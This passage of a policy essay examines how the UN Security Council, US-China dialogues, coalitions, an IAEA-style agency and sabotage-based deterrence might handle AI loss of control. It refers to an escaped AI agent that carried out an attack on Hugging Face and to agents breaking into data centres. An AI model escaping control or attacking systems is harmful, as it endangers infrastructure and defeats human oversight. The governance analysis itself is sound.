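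The Council could begin with an investigation under Article 34. If it found a threat, it could order states to search for copies of the model, deny those copies computing power and report what they found. It could also require the developer's home state to give other governments whatever they needed to recognise the model. This might include some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so the home state would probably resist.

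The home state's own duty would be clearest in this case, because the company's report would remove any doubt about what the state knew. Under the reasoning in Corfu Channel, the state should warn the three countries even if the Council did nothing.

The definition of a threat to the peace would be the same wherever the company was based, but the Council's ability to act would depend partly on the company's home country. If the company were American or Chinese, its own government could veto compulsory measures. Canada has no veto, so if the company were Canadian, the Council could impose measures on Canada unless a permanent member blocked them.

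### Whether the Council may make law

An order to track down one escaped model would be a response to a particular crisis, but an order that every state must license frontier AI would be closer to legislation, and some lawyers think the Council has no power to legislate. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* includes a 1996 legal assessment that describes this view as very reasonable when applied to binding rules that go beyond a specific case. It treats the resolutions on Iraq's weapons somewhat differently because they also enforced a treaty that Iraq had already accepted.

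The objection to the Security Council making general rules is mainly about consent. Governments usually accept such rules by joining a treaty, which their parliaments can often reject. The Council can bind 193 states with nine votes, as long as no permanent member vetoes. While the Council was preparing resolution 1540 in 2004, India complained that the Council was taking on powers to legislate for the whole international community. The complaint would be stronger for AI, because the United States and China could write rules for everyone else while vetoing any that would hurt their own companies.

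Defenders of the Council's power reply that Article 39 covers "any" threat, including one that could arise in many places at once, and that the list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended. They add that states consented in advance by accepting Article 25. There are also precedents, since the Council required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it adopted resolution 1540 unanimously. Many governments have since changed their laws and reported on what they have done. This suggests that they accept the Council's power, although some may have complied only to avoid trouble.

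The reply is strong enough to support a modest rule. Resolution 1540 specified what national laws had to achieve and largely left each state to decide how. The Council could similarly require governments to make developers report any system they cannot stop, and to give a national authority the power to shut such systems down. An expiry date would make the rule easier to defend as a response to a threat.

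A detailed code on AI training, licences and insurance would be much harder for the Security Council to justify. Resolution 1540 built on treaties that already defined and restricted the weapons concerned. No comparable treaty covers loss of control, and governments do not agree on what control means, so the Council would have to create the basic rule itself instead of closing a gap in existing rules.

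The Council can also influence the law without ordering anyone to do anything. The Center on International Cooperation argues that when states repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" at the Council and elsewhere, they help to form customary international law, which is unwritten law that develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. This route avoids the objection about legislation, but it can take a long time. It may also produce a rule that covers only the use of force, which is what many governments that use the phrase have in mind.

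## Whether Security Council involvement would reduce the danger

Even if the Council can lawfully treat a loss of control as a threat to the peace, doing so might not make anyone safer. Calling something a security threat changes who deals with it and what they are allowed to do. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

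### How a subject becomes a security threat

In securitisation theory, a speaker with some authority tells an audience that the existence of something it values is under threat, and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the audience agrees, leaders can justify measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. Until then, the speaker has only made a "securitising move". The move succeeds once leaders could justify such measures, even if they never take them.

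Within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council issued an order on the financing of terrorism, and governments went on to freeze people's assets without the usual hearings.

Governments can securitise an imaginary danger or neglect a real one, and the theory does not judge whether a threat is real. Speakers are more likely to succeed if they have standing with the audience and describe a point of no return and a way out. Buzan and his colleagues generally regarded securitisation as a failure of normal politics, in which people can still argue about drawbacks and alternatives. Critics have complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is. In the Council's case, the audience can reasonably be defined as whoever could grant or block the exceptional measures, above all the five permanent members.

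### Whether the Council accepted the claim

Yoshua Bengio's briefing in September 2026 fits this pattern closely. Arab News reported that he called the dangers "real and imminent" and said the Council faced "an unprecedented threat". In his account, the point of no return was an irreversible loss of control, and the way out was independent proof of safety. António Guterres had prepared the audience days earlier by naming runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

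Most of the measures the briefers requested were modest compared with the threat. Governments already require tests and incident reports for aircraft and medicines. Bengio's demand that developers prove a system safe before training it comes closest to an exceptional measure, because it could halt the most advanced work.

The Council adopted nothing, so as a body it did not accept the claim. France and Britain spoke as if they accepted it. China agreed that governments needed ways to respond to emergencies but devoted much of its speech to American dominance. The United States rejected any global controls and could use its veto to block the Council from adopting them.

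Donald Trump sounded different two months later, when he returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", and announced, without giving details, that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that at the summit itself he had called the technology "almost completely good" and promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". He may have accepted part of the warning, but there is no sign that the speeches in New York persuaded him, and he was also under pressure at home over a series of technology outages.

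Both governments had treated AI as a security matter for years, but each saw the other as the threat. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. Officials justify such unusual limits on ordinary business by citing the rivalry with China. The briefers in September therefore had to persuade governments that the systems themselves might be more dangerous than the rival, which was harder than persuading them that AI was a security issue.

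### What a security framing could add

Supporters of Council involvement hope it will get the attention of heads of government, who, unlike a technical agency, can overrule a trade ministry or a company. The evidence from 2026 that it does so is weak. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House the day after the Council met, but China's commerce ministry said the two countries had already held a first AI dialogue at recent trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Council probably matters more to governments without direct access to the two powers. Latvia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could raise their concerns with both of them, and with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, at one meeting.

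A stronger argument for involving the Council is that its resolutions can bind every state. Lee and Hedlin point out in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord signed by the companies sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. A resolution like the 2004 one on weapons proliferation could require every state to pass such a law, including states that have no frontier developers but where an escaped agent might rent a server.

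Shared reporting would help those countries most. If an AI agent exploited a flaw in Canada, a warning from Canada could give a Latvian hospital time to repair the same flaw before the agent attacked it. Reporting incidents to all governments would also make it harder for two rival governments to hide an incident from the others.

### What a security framing could cost

Secrecy is the most immediate drawback. Outsiders know a lot about the attack on Hugging Face because both companies and METR published what they found. If the American government had classified the incident, the Scientific Panel would have had much less to analyse. Officials would have had some good reasons to classify it, since the records contained working attack code, but scientists elsewhere can't prevent the behaviour without knowing how it arose.

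Security Council involvement could lead to military ownership of frontier AI. Defence ministries have money, secure computers and staff with security clearances, so a government that regards frontier AI as a grave threat might reasonably ask them to test it. The ministries would also have reasons to use the models they tested. Once a model became part of a military programme, the Scientific Panel could no longer examine it.

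The veto would probably make any binding text lenient towards American and Chinese companies. Work in the Council could also displace work elsewhere. Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it. The Assembly has long applied this rule loosely, and the rule would not stop general work on AI. But a government that disliked the Assembly's approach to a particular incident could invoke it.

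These drawbacks come mostly from the Council's exceptional powers. A yearly briefing by the Scientific Panel, or an agreed format for telling members about incidents, would involve little secrecy and would not hand anything to the armed forces. Neither would be binding, but the veto already largely prevents the Council from binding the two countries that matter most. A modest role would therefore keep most of the benefits the Council can realistically provide.

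### Whether the race is a choice

The most serious worry is that treating advanced AI as a security threat would speed up the AI race it was meant to slow. Bengio told the Council that the race was a choice and "not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A simple example with invented numbers shows when he would be right.

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or to develop AI carefully. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the careful state gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Racing also creates a risk of losing control of AI, which would reduce each state's payoff by 20, no matter whose system it was. This risk is *r* if one state races and *s* if both do.

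When its rival is careful, a state does better by racing only if 5 − 20*r* is more than 3, which means *r* is below 10%. When its rival is already racing, it does better by racing too if 2 − 20*s* is more than 1 − 20*r*, which is true whenever its own racing would add less than five percentage points to the risk.

| Risk if one state races / if both race | Rival is careful: payoff from racing / from care | Rival races: payoff from racing / from care | Best reply |
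|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 4% | 4.6 / 3 | 1.2 / 0.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 18% | 2 / 3 | −1.6 / −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% / 28% | 2 / 3 | −3.6 / −2 | Be careful, whatever the rival does |

When the risk is low, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both choose to race, and each ends up with a payoff of 1.2 when it could have had 3. Telling either state to choose differently would not help, because neither can improve its own payoff by changing course alone.

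Bengio's claim is much stronger in the middle row. Each state would prefer to be careful if it could be sure that the other would be too, and races only because it lacks that assurance. A trustworthy way to check on each other could therefore end the race without changing what either state wants.

The middle and bottom rows differ only in how much risk the second racer adds. It might add little if both states use similar methods or if the leader's system is the one most likely to escape, but a lot if the two make separate mistakes or if competition leads both to cut corners. Nobody has measured this added risk, which may matter as much as the total risk but gets far less attention.

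The choice to race also depends on how much a state believes it would gain by winning, and Trump believes one country can win the race outright. If a lone racer's benefit rose from 5 to 10, racing against a careful rival would be the better choice at any risk below 35%, and the states in the middle row would again face a prisoner's dilemma. A briefer who describes AI as powerful enough to endanger humanity may therefore persuade a president that it is dangerous, but may also persuade him that he has to get it first.

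Racing is clearly a choice for companies in the same country, although their government may be the one to make it. In the first row of the table, a penalty of 3 for racing would make taking care the best reply in every case. Congress could impose such a penalty on OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China, because each could veto it in the Security Council.

The example treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Real governments can slow down a little, see what the rival does and respond, which makes cooperation easier. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI teams and found that the danger could increase as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. An agreement to share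 information about safety failures may therefore be wiser than one to share everything.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are trying a narrow version of this. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. The two countries set the next round for November.

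On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first round, and officials were preparing the next one as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News.

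This is close to the opposite of securitisation. Trade officials meet often, are used to bargaining and have little reason to classify everything. But they could end up trading AI safety for soybean purchases, and the talks could suffer if the trade truce, which runs to 10 January 2027, lapses.

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

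That goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation. The agreement covers who commands military force, so it would not help engineers stop an escaped agent.

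Bessent's other remarks show how little the rivalry had eased. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He was responsible for building trust with China over AI, but according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, his department had also directed and written the new chip restrictions with the National Security Council, which helped to limit China's access to the technology.

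United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether the round took place as planned. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the dialogue from reporting accidents to preventing them.

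The channel is still mostly a promise. Public statements do not explain who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether either government would have much to report. The United States has no reporting law, and Lee and Hedlin note that its main agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's. China requires companies to test for safety and guard against loss of control, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no specialised central body.

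A government cannot verify that the other side is not withholding a warning. Nuclear accidents are easier to detect from abroad. In 1986 a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone about the explosion, and within months states had agreed on a treaty requiring early notification. An escaped AI agent may leave no such trace. In the July 2026 incident, the victim, Hugging Face, raised the alarm first but did not know who had attacked it. The two governments could still test the channel with practice alerts and agree in advance which kinds of incident they must report.

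### Coalitions and the G20

Like-minded states can move faster because they do not need either rival's consent. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies now answer a common questionnaire about how they follow it, and anyone can see which companies have answered but cannot verify what they say. A network of government testing institutes, whose founding members included the United States, Kenya and Singapore, has gone further by running joint tests of models. Its members can repeat one another's tests if companies give them access.

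The European Union has more power than most coalitions because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and the EU can fine them if they don't. This gives the EU some binding power over American companies, and no Security Council veto can block it. But it is much less clear how far the law covers a model that a company never releases, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company could also withhold a model from Europe and keep developing it.

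Coalitions are least effective at addressing the race between the United States and China, because if only careful states join, the rules change for those states but not for the two countries leading the race.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Ed Miliband told the Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were due to meet at the group's summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain will therefore take over a forum that both leaders already use. India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union are also members, though most African countries share the African Union's single seat.

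The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass laws. Its best precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which a London summit created in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The board develops international financial standards, national regulators put them into effect, and members review each other's progress. A similar board for AI could check whether a country had a reporting law and a competent testing agency, but it would rely on national regulators to inspect the laboratories. In 2009 every government had just seen how much damage a financial failure could do, but governments have not yet seen what an AI failure could do. American opposition alone would also prevent consensus.

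### An agency on the nuclear model

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect the largest projects. The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and review camera footage to check that no country has diverted fuel to weapons. They can do this because nuclear bombs require rare materials that are hard to make but measurable.

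The nearest equivalent for AI is computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and measure power use. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a developer's account of its training without monitoring the training constantly.

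Inspectors would know much less about the finished model. Someone can copy its weights onto a few hard drives, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Inspectors also could not tell from a count of chips whether the system had learned the wrong goal. An agency could therefore verify a limit on the size of training runs fairly well, but a rule that systems must be controllable would depend on safety tests that do not yet work reliably.

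The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, and the same five states can veto Council resolutions. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect Canada and Singapore but not the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed.

The agency's record with the Council is mixed. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and governments later gave them wider access. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of Council sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s, and regular inspections are probably part of the reason. An AI agency might likewise be useful even if it could not stop a determined state.

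### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take rivalry between states as given. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that each can prevent it by sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If states expect this response, it should deter them from trying to race ahead.

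In the earlier example, sabotage would reduce the benefit to a state that raced alone. If that benefit fell from 5 to 2, a state with a careful rival would do best to be careful too, even at the lowest risk in the table. MAIM could therefore discourage racing without requiring the states to trust each other. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest ways to make it more stable, such as agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

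Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation were among the critics who doubted the nuclear comparison. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it and can then retaliate, but under MAIM it must estimate how close its rival is to succeeding and strike before that happens. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) called this an observability problem. Satellites can show a new data centre but not a better training method, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks has defended deterrence as the best available option, but that is a reasonable reply only if alternatives such as verified agreements are unachievable.

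MAIM is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. It would deter a government that was trying to dominate others, but not a company that let an agent escape by accident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese data centre on its own, the intrusion would look much like the first steps of sabotage, and China might respond with sabotage of its own. Any such deterrent would need a way for each side to report incidents and be believed.

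According to VOA, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, it matters less which country builds one first, and sabotage could at most delay the danger. A strike on a data centre would also bring AI before the Security Council as a conventional question of war and peace, and the attacker and the target would probably both have a veto.
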